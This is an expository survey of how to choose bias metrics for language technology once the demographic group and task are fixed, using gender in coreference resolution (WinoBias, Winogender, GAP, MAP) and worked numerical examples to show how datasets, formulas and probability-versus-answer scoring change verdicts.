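# Choosing a bias metric when the demographic group and the task are already fixed

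## What a bias measure is and what remains to be chosen

Bias in language technology is a harmful, systematic difference in how software that reads or writes text treats social groups. Examples are a translation program that makes every doctor male and a CV filter that passes over qualified women. Researchers have built many measures of such differences. Even a tester who has already chosen to study gender in one task will find several measures designed for that purpose, and they often give different results.

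*On Measures of Biases and Harms in NLP* (Dev, Sheng and colleagues, 2021) defines a bias measure as one or more metrics applied to a dataset. (NLP is natural language processing, the field that builds software to work with human language.) The dataset is a set of test items, written by hand or generated. The metric is the formula that scores a model's outputs on those items. A task is the job the model does, such as translating or answering questions. A demographic dimension is an aspect of identity, such as gender, race or age, on which the tester compares groups. Because the test items are text, the tester needs a proxy to represent group membership, such as a name, a pronoun or an occupation.

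Coreference resolution, the task of working out which words in a text refer to the same person or thing, makes a convenient example. Van der Wal, Bachmann and colleagues (2022), in *Undesirable Biases in NLP*, illustrate it with a sentence from a dataset called WinoBias: "The secretary called the physician and told him about a new patient." The pronoun stands for the physician. A twin sentence has "her" in place of "him", and nothing else changes. Suppose a tester writes 100 such pairs, all about jobs that people associate with men, and the system finds the right person in 90 of the "him" sentences but only 70 of the "her" sentences. Then

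score = 90% − 70% = 20 percentage points.

The 200 sentences are the dataset, the subtraction is the metric, and the pronoun is the proxy for gender. The score is signed, so plus 20 means that the system does better when the physician is a man, and minus 20 would mean the reverse. Without the sign, the score would give only the size of the difference.

### Kinds of harm, and where to look for them

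A score of 20 points matters because the behaviour it measures can harm people. Researchers distinguish two broad kinds of harm. Allocational harm occurs when a group unfairly gets fewer resources or opportunities, such as jobs, loans or medical care. Representational harm lies in how a system portrays, overlooks or serves a group. Dev and colleagues divide representational harm into stereotyping, disparagement (treating a group as less worthy of respect), dehumanization, erasure (failing to represent a group adequately) and poor quality of service. Poor service can be a representational harm even when nobody is insulted. Gallegos, Rossi and colleagues (2024), in *Bias and Fairness in Large Language Models*, give an example from earlier research in which language-identification software failed to recognise African-American English as English more often than it failed on equivalent sentences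 in the standard dialect. The two kinds of harm can also overlap. If a hiring system processes one dialect poorly, its speakers may miss out on jobs.

An extrinsic measure uses a system's outputs on a task. Orgad and Belinkov (2022), in *Choose Your Lenses*, imagine a CV filter and compute its true positive rate for each gender, which is the share of qualified candidates of that gender whom the filter selects. If the rate is higher for men, the employer overlooks a larger share of qualified women than of qualified men.

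An intrinsic measure uses a model's internal representations or word probabilities, apart from any application. The best-known, the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), uses word embeddings, the lists of numbers by which a model represents words. Words with related meanings have similar lists, so WEAT can measure whether male names are closer to "career" and female names closer to "family". Orgad and Belinkov point out that even if they are, it is unclear who is harmed or how.

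There is still a case for measuring bias inside the model. Developers put one large model into many products, and van der Wal and colleagues argue that a result from one product may not apply to another. A developer who knows about an internal bias can predict its effects in a new use, though the predictions need testing, and can look for the cause of a harmful output. Their argument depends on the internal measure being related to the model's behaviour, which has to be established with evidence.

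Gallegos and colleagues prefer to sort metrics by what they require from the model. Embedding-based metrics require its internal lists of numbers. Probability-based metrics require the probabilities it assigns to words, which show, for instance, whether it rates "he is an engineer" as more likely than "she is an engineer". Generated-text metrics require only the text it writes, which the tester then scores with a word list or a second program. This scheme is practical because many companies sell access only to a model's text, which rules out many metrics. The terms "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" are used less consistently. Orgad and Belinkov count the engineer comparison as extrinsic, whereas other authors use "intrinsic" for anything found in a model before it is adapted to a specific task.

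### Why the group and the task do not settle the matter

For gender bias in coreference resolution, Dev and colleagues list five published measures. Two use identity terms as the proxy for gender and three use occupations, and the five do not all address the same harms.

Picking one of the five datasets still leaves the metric to be chosen, because a dataset can be used with more than one. The WinoBias paper proposed the gap in performance between stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences. Orgad and Belinkov tabulated which metrics can run on which datasets, and matched WinoBias with at least thirteen kinds. A paper would call its result "gender bias" whether it counted how often the system's answer changes when the pronoun does, counted how often the system prefers the stereotypical reading, or used the same sentences to probe the model's internals.

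Orgad and Belinkov examined 36 papers that proposed ways of reducing bias. Those that tested a real task typically reported three or fewer extrinsic metrics, usually without explaining the choice. Only two papers reported more, one with six and the other with nine or ten. (Their paper is inconsistent on how many studies reported only intrinsic metrics, giving a third in one passage and most in another.) The choice of metrics can affect a paper's conclusion. They mention a method for removing bias that beat an older method on two of three metrics. If its inventors had reported only the third, readers would have drawn the opposite conclusion.

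More recent counts of other aspects of practice are no more encouraging. In *This Prompt is Measuring &lt;MASK&gt;*, Goldfarb-Tarrant, Ungless and colleagues (2023) examined 90 tests that give a language model prompts or sentence templates, and could not tell what a good model was supposed to do in 22% of the tests. In *Bias is a Math Problem, AI Bias is a Technical Problem*, Ghosh and Wilson (2025) reviewed 189 papers from ten years of major conferences. Of these, 82% offered no working definition of "bias" beyond a technical one, although 79.9% studied gender, which has the most earlier work to draw on.

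Companies that build models report their evaluations less thoroughly than academics do. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) graded 186 reports that developers issued with their models, on a scale from 0 (nothing reported) to 3 (enough detail to understand the evaluation). Across seven kinds of social impact, developers' reports averaged 0.77, while outside evaluators' reports averaged 2.64. Developers' reporting on bias had also declined. Meta, for example, described its bias tests in detail for its early Llama models but mentioned them only vaguely for its latest release in the study. One commercial developer said in an interview that bias is "something we downplay."

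The choice of measure matters because different measures can rank the same models differently. In *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking*, Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026) applied ten measures of occupational gender bias to the same ten models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4. Eight of the measures detected bias, but those eight agreed no better than chance on which models were more biased than others.

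### The choices that stay open

Once the group and the task are fixed, five choices remain: which harm to look for, which test data and proxy to use, which formula to apply, where in the system to measure bias, and how closely the measurement should reflect real use and real decisions.

Choosing which harm to measure also means choosing what the model ought to do. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues discuss a published test built on the sentence "People who came from [blank] are pirates." Under this test, a model is biased if it favours particular countries, say Somalia over Austria. Austria is landlocked, so a model would have to ignore geography to give both countries equal odds, and it is not obvious that anyone wants that. Occupations raise the same difficulty. One tester may want a model's associations to match real employment figures without exaggerating them, while another may want no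 association between gender and job at all. A model that meets one of these standards will fail the other. Most tests are built on the second view, with no argument given for it.

In the test data, the proxy for the group can be an identity term ("woman"), a pronoun, a name, a social role or a feature of dialect. The mix of items also affects the score. Orgad and Belinkov trained a model to predict people's occupations from short biographies, then evaluated the same model on test sets with different gender balances. One fairness metric gave 1.94 on the original set, 0.74 when they balanced the genders in each profession by repeating examples, and 9.15 when they did so by deleting examples. Wording can matter as much. *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026) reports that the framing of a question systematically alters the bias it reveals, and that questions which make a model compare groups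 elicit a good deal of bias.

Then comes the formula. Gallegos and colleagues write the usual requirement of fairness between groups as

|M(G) − M(G′)| ≤ ε,

where G and G′ are two groups, M is some statistic calculated for each, and ε is the largest gap the tester will tolerate. M could be accuracy, or the true positive rate, or the false positive rate (the share of unsuitable candidates whom the filter lets through). Nothing in the formula decides between them. For a CV filter, Orgad and Belinkov suggest that one might forgive a gap in false positives more readily than a gap in true positives, because the latter shuts out people who deserved the job. The variety is smaller than it looks, though. Czarnowska, Vyas and Shah (2021), in *Quantifying Social Biases in NLP*, surveyed 146 papers and reduced their metrics to three general forms. Differences in the results then came down to differences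 in how researchers had filled in the parameters.

A tester has to choose between measuring bias in the model's internal representations (an intrinsic measure) and in its behavior on the task (an extrinsic measure), and cannot assume that the more convenient one will do. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020), in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, compared the two across hundreds of trained models and found no reliable correlation that held across tasks and languages.

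Even an extrinsic measure can fail to capture what happens to people. For instance, a model may score every applicant, but the employer interviews only the top five. *Do Prevalent Bias Metrics Capture Allocational Harms from LLMs?* (2025) tested ten large language models on two tasks like this, where only some candidates receive limited resources. Common metrics, including the average performance gap between groups, did not reliably capture who lost out. Most prompt-based tests are even further from the decision. Of the 90 in the 2023 review, 68% addressed only the general-purpose model, before anyone had built it into a product.

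### Reliability, validity and agreement

Choosing between measures requires a way to judge them. Van der Wal and colleagues take theirs from psychometrics, the branch of psychology that measures things nobody can observe directly, such as intelligence.

Reliability is the degree to which a measure gives the same result on a fresh sample of test items. When measuring height, for comparison, a ruler fixed to a wall gives steadier readings than a tape held by hand. With a bias measure, much of the variation comes from the items. Thirty sentences are a small sample of all those the tester might have written, and another thirty could rank the models differently. A common check is to split the items into two halves, score every model on each half, and see whether the results agree.

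Validity is the degree to which a measure captures what it is said to capture. High reliability does not guarantee it. A test made of one question copied fifty times would be perfectly consistent, but you would learn very little from it. Van der Wal and colleagues describe a subtler failure. A small model that cannot follow the test's instructions answers more or less at random, and random answers do not favour men or women, so the model gets a low bias score. That score reflects incompetence but is read as fairness. Scores can also become uninformative at the top of the range. Guey and colleagues found that two widely cited question sets were saturated, meaning that nearly all the models gave neutral answers and got nearly the same score, so the sets could no longer be used to tell them apart.

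Nobody has a perfect bias measure to check the others against, so researchers use correlation and rank agreement to test whether measures that should agree do. Correlation (usually Pearson's *r*) runs from −1 to 1. It is close to 1 when the scores from two measures rise together along a straight line, around 0 when they have no linear relationship, and negative when one rises as the other falls. Rank agreement considers only the order of the scores. Kendall's tau takes every pair of models, counts the pairs that both measures put in the same order, subtracts the pairs they put in opposite orders, and divides by the total number of pairs. It also runs from −1 to 1. Kendall's *W* gives the rank agreement among three or more measures, on a scale from 0 to 1.

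The two can come apart badly, as four invented models show (higher means more biased):

| Model | Measure 1 | Measure 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 3 |
| B | 2 | 2 |
| C | 3 | 1 |
| D | 10 | 10 |

The correlation is high, at 0.92, but tau is (3 − 3) / 6 = 0, because the measures agree on the three pairs that include D and disagree on the other three. Model D produces nearly all of the correlation. A tester who only wants to avoid the worst model can use either measure, but the choice matters for finding the best one, because Measure 1 ranks A first and Measure 2 ranks C first.

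When two real measures disagree like this, Guey and colleagues insist on checking their reliability before interpreting the disagreement, since two noisy measures will disagree even when they are meant to capture the same thing. If both are reliable, they probably capture different things. They may then be complementary, meaning that each captures a harm or behaviour that matters for the decision, and the tester needs both. Two measures are similar if they lead to the same verdicts because they capture the same thing, in which case the tester can use either one.

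## Which harm the test data captures: gender in coreference resolution

The published gender datasets for coreference resolution capture different harms. In "Ana phoned the clinic because she felt ill", a coreference system should group "Ana" with "she" and leave "the clinic" out. Other programs use these groups, so a mistake in coreference can cause mistakes in those programs. *Toward Gender-Inclusive Coreference Resolution* (Cao and Daumé, 2019) gives the example of a program that extracts work experience from CVs. If its designers assumed that a person's pronouns never change, it may miss some jobs held by a trans candidate whose pronouns have changed. A search engine that ranks pages by how often they mention someone may miss pages about a person whose pronouns it cannot resolve.

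### The five harms in more detail

To tell which harm a dataset captures, a tester needs fuller definitions of the five representational harms that Dev and colleagues distinguish.

Stereotyping applies an overgeneralised belief about a group to the individuals in it. The belief has to be so well known that an ordinary member of the society could guess it. Disparagement treats a group as less worthy of respect and doesn't require a shared belief. Swapping the group helps to tell the two apart. "[Group] are the worst kind of people" is an insult whichever group is named, so it is disparagement. "Women are bad drivers" expresses a familiar stereotype, which disappears when "men" replaces "women".

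Dehumanization is a form of disparagement that denies a group's shared humanity, for instance by likening its members to vermin or treating them as if they lacked emotions, agency or intelligence. An insult can also disparage a group without dehumanizing it.

Erasure can be unintentional, and a group's small size does not excuse it. The United States has fewer female surgeons than male ones, but a system that behaves as if there were no female surgeons erases them. Poor quality of service means the system works less well for one group than for another. A single output can cause several of these harms at once.

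### Occupations as the proxy: WinoBias and Winogender

In 2018 two teams independently built datasets of sentences about people at work. Zhao, Wang and colleagues introduced WinoBias, which has 3,160 sentences about 40 occupations, in *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution*. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) gives this example: "The physician hired the secretary because he was overwhelmed with clients." The pronoun refers to the physician whether it is "he" or "she". Women made up 38% of physicians in the US labour statistics that the WinoBias team used, so the "he" version is pro-stereotypical and the "she" version is anti-stereotypical.

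A system needs knowledge of the world to solve that sentence, which makes it Type 1. In a Type 2 sentence, such as the earlier one about the secretary who called the physician and "told him about a new patient", grammar is enough, because "him" cannot refer to the person doing the telling. The pronoun marks gender in both types, but Dev and colleagues class the proxy as occupation, because the score depends on whether the pronoun fits the job's usual gender:

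WinoBias score = F1 (pro-stereotypical) − F1 (anti-stereotypical).

F1 combines precision, the share of the system's links that are right, with recall, the share of the right links that it finds. On the development half of the data, a leading neural system of the time had an F1 of 76.0 on pro-stereotypical Type 1 sentences and 49.4 on anti-stereotypical ones, a gap of 26.6 points. Its gap on Type 2 was 13.5. A rule-based system had larger gaps of 39.2 on Type 1 and 21.3 on Type 2. The average gap across three systems and both types was 21.1.

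The two conditions depend on whether women make up more or less than half of an occupation's workforce, which is a cruder division than the word "stereotype" suggests. Editors were 52% women and salespeople 48%, so a male editor counts as anti-stereotypical, though few readers would find one surprising.

Zhao and colleagues then retrained the neural system. They anonymised names, used word embeddings with less gender bias, and added a copy of the training text with male and female swapped. On the test half of WinoBias, the gaps shrank to 2.1 and 0.4 points. Retraining reduced the system's reliance on stereotypes without improving its average performance on Type 1 sentences, which stayed at 61.3 because the pro-stereotypical score fell from 74.9 to 62.4 while the anti-stereotypical score rose from 47.7 to 60.3.

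The second team, Rudinger, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), built Winogender, a set of 720 sentences covering 60 occupations. Their paper, *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution*, shares its main title with the first team's. Each sentence mentions one person by occupation and a second person whose description is meant to suggest no gender. In one example, a paramedic performs CPR on a passenger "even though she knew it was too late", so "she" is the paramedic. The paired sentence ends "even though she was already dead", so "she" is the passenger. Every sentence also has a version with "he" and one with "they", a pronoun that WinoBias does not test.

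The team first counted how often a system changed its answer when "he" became "she". A rule-based system did so in 68% of pairs, a statistical one in 28% and a neural one in 13%. They also recorded how often each system linked the pronoun to the occupation:

| System (2018) | "he" | "she" | "they" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based | 72% | 29% | 1% |
| Statistical | 71% | 63% | 50% |
| Neural | 87% | 80% | 36% |

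The occupation is the right answer in half of the sentences, so a perfect system would have 50% in every cell, but a system can also reach 50% by making mistakes that cancel out. Comparing "he" with "she" makes the neural system look the fairest, since it changed its answer least often, while comparing either pronoun with "they" makes the statistical system look the fairest. Rudinger and colleagues found that systems often linked "they" to neither person, possibly because the word can also be plural.

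The differences between "he" and "she" followed stereotypes. The more women an occupation employed, the more a system tended to link it to "she" rather than "he", with correlations between 0.31 and 0.55. Systems also exaggerated the imbalance. In the US, 38.5% of managers were women, but none of the three systems ever identified a manager as a woman.

Dev and colleagues label both datasets as tests of stereotyping and erasure. Some items capture a familiar belief, such as that doctors are men, while others capture a general shortage of one gender in text, and the score combines the two. They add that neither dataset measures quality of service, but accept that readers may interpret the harms differently. A different interpretation seems right for the "they" column, because a system that almost never links that pronoun to the worker serves some people badly.

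### Names and pronouns as the proxy: GAP and MAP

Webster, Recasens and colleagues (2018), in *Mind the GAP*, avoided occupations. GAP contains 8,908 pronoun–name pairs from Wikipedia, half with masculine pronouns and half with feminine ones. One passage introduces McFerran's horse farm and goes on: "After his death in 1885, John E. Green acquired the farm." The system has to decide whether "his" refers to McFerran or to Green. Both names in a GAP passage belong to people of the same gender, so the pronoun's gender does not give the answer away. The score is a ratio:

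GAP score = F1 (feminine) / F1 (masculine).

A score of 1 means equal performance, and a lower score means the system does worse on women. Four systems of the time scored between 0.82 and 0.92. Dev and colleagues classify GAP as a test of only quality of service.

The neural system that scored 0.92, the best of the four, also had a gap of 26.6 points on WinoBias. The two results are compatible. A system could resolve every male doctor and every female nurse correctly, and get every female doctor and male nurse wrong. With equal numbers of each, it would be right half the time for men and half the time for women, so a ratio like GAP's would be a perfect 1, while the WinoBias gap would be as large as possible.

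The ratio depends on the text used to calculate it. Webster and colleagues also calculated it on OntoNotes, a general collection of texts in which fewer than a quarter of the gendered pronouns are feminine. The neural system had the best ratio of the four on GAP but the worst on OntoNotes, 0.75. A rule-based system went from 0.82 to 1.12, which favours women. The feminine OntoNotes scores are less certain than the GAP scores because they come from only 104 groups of mentions.

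GAP covers only "he" and "she". For their dataset MAP (Maybe Ambiguous Pronoun), Cao and Daumé collected new Wikipedia passages in which the two names may differ in gender, then removed clues to gender one kind at a time. One passage concerns Rebekah Johnson Bobbitt, the younger sister of Lyndon B. Johnson. In the altered version, "she" becomes "they", "sister" becomes "sibling", "Mrs." disappears, and initials with random surnames replace the names (Bobbitt becomes M. Booth). Other passages use neopronouns, newer gender-neutral pronouns such as "xey" and "ze". The score is how much accuracy drops from the original text to the altered text. Accuracy fell sharply for the five systems they tested when neutral pronouns replaced "he" and "she". Dev and colleagues label MAP as a test of quality of service and erasure, because a system that cannot process nonbinary people's pronouns leaves those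 people out.

The drop in accuracy is hard to interpret because some of it must come from missing information. In the original passage, "she" rules out Lyndon Johnson, whereas "they" does not, and human readers also became less accurate when the pronouns changed. Cao and Daumé's second dataset, GICoref, gives clearer evidence. It contains 95 real documents, including articles about nonbinary people and fan fiction. Cao and Daumé checked whether each system detected a pronoun at all, regardless of whom it linked the pronoun to. The systems found at least 95% of binary pronouns, about 90% of uses of "they" and about 13% of neopronouns, and two of the five found no neopronouns. Detecting a pronoun doesn't require guessing anyone's gender, so missing information cannot explain these failures.

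Dev and colleagues label none of the four main datasets as testing for disparagement or dehumanization, so a system could pass all four without being tested for either.

### A clean result on WinoBias and a failure on "they"

An invented system shows how far the verdicts can diverge. Suppose a developer removes its bias between "he" and "she" by the gender-swapping method, but the system recognises "he" and "she" as the only pronouns for one person and treats "they" as always plural. It could produce these results:

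| Test | Comparison | Result | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| WinoBias | with stereotype / against it | 62 / 62 | gap of 0 |
| GAP | masculine / feminine | 65 / 65 | ratio of 1 |
| Winogender sentences | "he" and "she" / "they" | 62 / 3 | gap of 59 |

The first two results are sound for "he" and "she", which the system does treat alike. But a company that processes text about nonbinary people would be badly misled if it relied on those results alone. The example is realistic, because the rule-based system of 2018 linked "they" to the occupation in 1% of sentences, and swapping "he" and "she" in the training text gives a system no extra training on other pronouns. Both original teams warned that a test like theirs can reveal bias but cannot prove its absence.

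Language models have since become much better at "they", though their difficulty with neopronouns persisted for some time. According to *Do They Understand Them?* (2025), an earlier benchmark, MISGENDERED, tested whether models could correctly use a person's declared pronouns. Accuracy with neopronouns fell below 10% when the models had no worked examples.

Hartmann (2026), in *Who is the Pronoun Pro?*, compared how well people and models could tell whether "they" in 174 Reddit comments meant several people, someone unspecified (as in "any expert worth their salt") or one particular person. The best model, Kimi K3, was right 94.5% of the time, and only one of the 73 human annotators did better. But Kimi K3 was significantly worse when "they" meant one particular person than when it was plural, a difference the human annotators did not show. The test is not enough for a tester concerned about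 nonbinary people, because its category for one particular person also includes people whose gender the writer did not know, and the test does not cover neopronouns.

### Faulty items

A dataset can be aimed at the right harm and still miss it. Blodgett, Lopez and colleagues (2021), in *Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon*, inspected WinoBias, Winogender and two datasets for language models, StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs. The last two present pairs of sentences and record how often a model rates the more stereotypical one as more probable. The researchers labelled all 120 Winogender templates and random samples of 100 items from the other datasets. The second column below also accepts items whose only faults are basic ones, such as a typing error or a wrong answer key:

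| Dataset | No faults found | At most basic faults |
|---|---|---|
| Winogender | 58% | 59% |
| WinoBias, Type 2 (grammar) | 38% | 48% |
| WinoBias, Type 1 (world knowledge) | 22% | 28% |
| StereoSet, within a sentence | 6% | 10% |
| StereoSet, next sentence | 0% | 9% |
| CrowS-Pairs | 3% | 7% |

Correcting the basic errors would therefore fix few items. Many of the remaining faults concern what an item measures. One StereoSet item, supposedly about race, follows a remark about liking Norwegian salmon with sentences about an exchange student. A CrowS-Pairs item compares a Scottish racehorse with an American one. In a WinoBias item, a labourer persuades a clerk to give up "because he was stronger" or "because she was stronger". If a system handles the two versions differently, the cause could be that it associates men with strength, rather than anything to do with labourers.

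Some faults distort a bias score more than others. Another WinoBias item has a supervisor berating an accountant "for his poor behavior", and the answer key wrongly lists the supervisor as the one who behaved badly. A system that ignores gender will get both the "his" and the "her" version wrong, so its accuracy falls but its gap does not change. Blodgett and colleagues did not measure how much the faults alter real models' scores, so their percentages justify caution about old results but do not overturn them.

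Human checks do not catch everything either. Rudinger and colleagues had ten people answer every Winogender sentence, and the majority agreed with the intended answer in 718 of 720 cases. This showed that the pronouns were clear, but it did not test whether the words for the second person in each sentence were free of gender associations. Blodgett and colleagues object that "homeowner", for example, carries such associations.

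In *WinoPron*, Gautam, Steuer and colleagues (2024) found further problems in Winogender, including typing errors and the treatment of different forms of a pronoun as equivalent. On the corrected sentences, every model they tested resolved forms such as "him" and "them" less accurately than forms such as "he". Two occupations could therefore get different scores on the original sentences because one occupation's sentence used "he" and the other's used "him".

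### Datasets that mix harms

Even without faulty items, one score can mix two harms. Dev and colleagues give an example from textual entailment, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. A 2019 dataset by Dev and three other researchers fills the template "[group] are [adjective]" with nationalities and with good or bad qualities. The resulting sentences include both stereotypes, such as "Canadians are nice", and general insults, such as "Uzbekistanis are bad", which draws on no widely known belief about Uzbekistan.

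Suppose that half of the items are stereotypes and half are insults. One model makes biased inferences on 40% of the stereotypes and none of the insults, and another does the reverse. Both get an overall score of 20%, although a developer would need to fix different things. Separate scores would show the difference, but someone would first have to sort the items. The swap test helps, because an insult still makes sense with another nationality and a stereotype usually does not. The sorting also depends on where the person doing it lives, since a belief about Canadians may be common knowledge in one country and unknown in another. Dev and colleagues acknowledge that their framework reflects a US perspective and that other cultures may need different definitions.

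The same difficulty arises in sentiment analysis, the task of judging how positive or negative a text is. In 2018, Kiritchenko and Mohammad built a dataset of simple sentences in which they varied names, pronouns and other signs of identity, and compared the sentiment scores that systems gave them. Some of the sentences touch on the stereotype of the "Angry Black Woman". Others match no stereotype, and Dev and colleagues interpret them as testing whether society allows members of a group to show a full range of emotions. They class the denial of that range as dehumanization. The label is debatable, because a slightly different sentiment score is very different from treating someone as less than human. But if one accepts it, the metric cannot distinguish stereotyping from dehumanization, and the only way to tell them apart is to read the templates, word lists and names.

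### When the data decides and when the metric does

In coreference resolution, a system can do little except link a pronoun to a person or fail to. Researchers usually score the links with accuracy or F1. A ten-point gap in F1 looks the same whether the test items involve stereotyped jobs or names from Wikipedia, so researchers have to infer the harm from the items. Dev and colleagues find the same pattern in other constrained tasks, such as classification, where the model chooses from a limited set of outputs.

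In open-ended text generation, unlike coreference resolution, the prompt alone does not determine which harm the tester will find. A model asked to continue "The new nurse came in and" could do so in many ways. A toxicity metric would detect abuse, which relates to disparagement, while a count of pronouns could show that the model never writes about male nurses, which relates to erasure. Dev and colleagues cite a 2021 study that scored generated text for sentiment, toxicity, regard (how favourably the text presents a group) and emotional language, each of which captures something different.

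Winogender is one exception to this rule, because the harm it captures depends on which pronouns are compared. Comparing "he" with "she" tests mainly for stereotyping, while comparing both with "they" in the same sentences shows who gets left out. The choice of dataset also limits which metrics can be used. Orgad and Belinkov matched WinoBias with at least thirteen kinds of metric but could match GAP with only two, one of which required adding a counterpart of another gender to every example.

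## How the formula changes the verdict on the same outputs

Two reasonable formulas can give opposite verdicts on the same outputs. Small examples with made-up numbers illustrate most of the reasons.

### The parts of a metric

Imagine a sentiment classifier that wrongly labels positive sentences as negative. It does this to 5% of the positive sentences about young people, 5% of those about middle-aged people and 20% of those about old people. Czarnowska and colleagues describe metrics for such outputs with two functions. The scoring function φ summarises the outputs for one group, here as a false negative rate. The comparison function d turns the groups' scores into one number, usually by subtraction. The metrics then fall into three families:

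pairwise = (1/N) Σ d(φ(Sᵢ), φ(Sⱼ)), summed over all pairs of groups

background = (1/N) Σ d(φ(B), φ(Sᵢ)), summed over all groups

multi-group = d(φ(S₁), φ(S₂), …, φ(Sₖ))

Sᵢ is the set of test items about group i, B is a background set, and N is the number of comparisons.

If d is the absolute difference, the pairwise metric gives 10 points, the average of 0, 15 and 15. If the background is all the items together, with an error rate of 10%, the background metric gives 6.7 points, the average of 5, 5 and 10. A multi-group metric that takes the range gives 15 points. All three results are correct, but they measure different things. A pairwise metric measures how far apart two groups typically are, a background metric measures how far groups are from a chosen standard, and a multi-group metric shows whether age makes any difference at all. The background metric also depends on which standard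 is chosen. With middle-aged people as the background, the young differ by 0 points and the old by 15, so the average is 7.5.

Each family also has two versions. The group version pools each group's items, then compares the groups. The counterfactual version compares copies of one sentence that differ only in the group they mention, then averages the results across sentences. Suppose a classifier gives one sentence a 0.8 probability of being positive when it mentions a woman and 0.6 when it mentions a man, and does the reverse for a second sentence. Both groups average 0.7, so the group version measures no bias. The counterfactual version, using absolute differences, measures a gap of 0.2.

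Czarnowska and colleagues found 26 published metrics that compare a system's performance across groups, and 22 of them fit this scheme. To see how much the choices matter, they trained RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, to classify sentiment into two or three categories and to find names of places and people in text. For sentiment they used 60 sentence templates for each of seven demographic dimensions, split equally among positive, neutral and negative. They then applied many metrics to the same outputs.

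The scoring function mattered most. In the two-category classifier, a metric based on false negatives showed prominent bias concerning cis people (those who are not transgender), while the equivalent metric based on false positives showed none. The classifier was treating positive sentences about cis people differently, which a tester counting only false positives would have missed. Czarnowska and colleagues suggest choosing between the two according to which error does more harm. Mistaking praise of a group for criticism can reinforce a negative stereotype, so false negatives matter more for sentiment. In convictions for minor crimes, false positives matter more, because a wrongful conviction can damage a person's life for years.

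The comparison also found that two influential metrics add up the groups' differences without dividing by the number of groups. Ten groups that each differ from the background by 2 points therefore score 20, while three such groups score 6. Correcting this made the measured bias much lower. Averaging can instead hide bias, because a large difference for a few groups gets diluted by the rest. The name-finding model, for example, recognised countries much less consistently across levels of wealth than the averaged scores suggested. Reporting each group's results separately avoids this problem.

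When error rates are low, a ratio can make the same gap look large or negligible, depending on whether it compares error rates or accuracies. If a system makes errors on 1% of sentences about men and 2% of those about women, the ratio of the error rates is 2, while the ratio of the accuracies, 99% to 98%, is 1.01. The difference between the groups is one percentage point with either measure.

Some researchers use a significance test in place of a metric. The test estimates how likely differences at least as large as those observed would be if the system treated the groups alike, but it doesn't measure how large the differences are. For nationality, the test gave a probability of about 1 in 70 trillion in the three-category classifier, so the difference was almost certainly real. But it was also small, and the metrics showed less bias for nationality than for any of the other six dimensions.

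### Final answers and probabilities

A classifier normally gives each possible label a probability and returns the most probable one as its answer. A bias metric can use either the probabilities or the answer. Of the 16 group metrics that Czarnowska and colleagues sorted, 13 used answers, while all the counterfactual metrics used probabilities.

A metric based on probabilities and one based on final answers can disagree in either direction. Suppose a model guesses the gender of ten people and each time gives "man" a probability of 0.55 and "woman" 0.45. The gap in probability is only 0.10, but all ten answers are "man". Another model, deciding on loans, gives "approve" a probability of 0.95 for men and 0.60 for women. Everyone gets the loan, so the final answers show no bias, although the probabilities differ by 0.35. A woman with a slightly weaker application might be refused.

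In *When the Top Answer Decides*, Havinga (2026) measured both average probabilities and top answers in six "decision models", language models that choose among fixed options so that other software can act on the top answer. In one test, the models were asked who had written a child's phrase that contained no clue to gender. A model called clef-flash gave "girl" an average probability of 0.59 against "boy", but "girl" made up 89% of its top answers that named either. The test used only eight phrases, so the exact figures could easily change with different ones, but the amplification follows from the arithmetic whenever a model leans the same way on most items.

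A consistent preference can change few decisions. Havinga also gave the models yes/no decisions about people, such as whether to grant a loan or a visa. Five of the six gave women a significantly higher probability of the favourable answer, by at most 1.5 percentage points on average. Changing a man to a woman altered between 34 and 110 of 3,150 top answers, or 1% to 3.5%. Some of the changes in one commercial model, Jev, were noise, because 135 of its 9,450 answers changed when Havinga repeated the requests.

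Tests that compare two sentences raise the same issue. Kumar (2026), in *Lost in Translation*, scored ten open models on 362 English items and their translations into seven languages. Each item pairs a stereotyped continuation with a counter-stereotyped one. A score of 0.5 means the model finds them equally likely, and a higher score means it finds the stereotyped one more likely. The English average was 0.536, which looks close to neutral, yet the stereotyped continuation was more likely on 63% of the items. The choice of metric also affected comparisons between languages. In Chinese, the average score was reliably lower than in English for three of the ten models, but the share of items on which the stereotyped continuation was more likely was reliably lower for eight.

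For a system already in use, the metric should measure the output the application uses. If the software acts on the top answer, the tester should count top answers. If it ranks people by probability, the tester should compare probabilities, because small gaps can change the order. Czarnowska and colleagues recommend at least one metric of each kind, which makes sense for a developer who doesn't yet know how customers will use the model.

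### Neutrality, skew and stereotype

Even with the same probabilities, the result depends on whether differences in opposite directions can cancel. Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2024), in *Bias in Language Models*, use three formulas for gender and occupation. For each job, let m be the probability that the model refers to a man and f the probability that it refers to a woman, with m + f = 1. Let s be the probability of the gender that is the majority in that job and a the probability of the other gender. Then

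neutrality = average of |m − f|

skew = average of (m − f)

stereotype = average of (s − a).

Consider two jobs held mostly by men and two held mostly by women. Three invented models give these probabilities of a man:

| | Male-typed jobs | Female-typed jobs | Neutrality | Skew | Stereotype |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.9, 0.9 | 0.1, 0.1 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Model 2 | 0.9, 0.9 | 0.9, 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
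| Model 3 | 0.1, 0.1 | 0.9, 0.9 | 0.8 | 0 | −0.8 |

Neutrality is 0.8 for all three models, because every job is equally far from an even split. The models differ in their skew and stereotype scores. Model 1 follows stereotypes perfectly but mentions men and women equally often overall, so its skew is 0. Model 2 writes about men nearly all the time, whatever the job. Its male nurses cancel out its male engineers, so its stereotype score is 0. Model 3 reverses the stereotypes.

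A tester needs skew to check for erasure and the stereotype score to check for stereotyping. Ranking models from lowest to highest stereotype score would put Model 3 first, although it associates gender with jobs as strongly as Model 1 does. A tester who wants no association at all should look for scores near zero and also check neutrality, because positive and negative differences can cancel within the stereotype score too.

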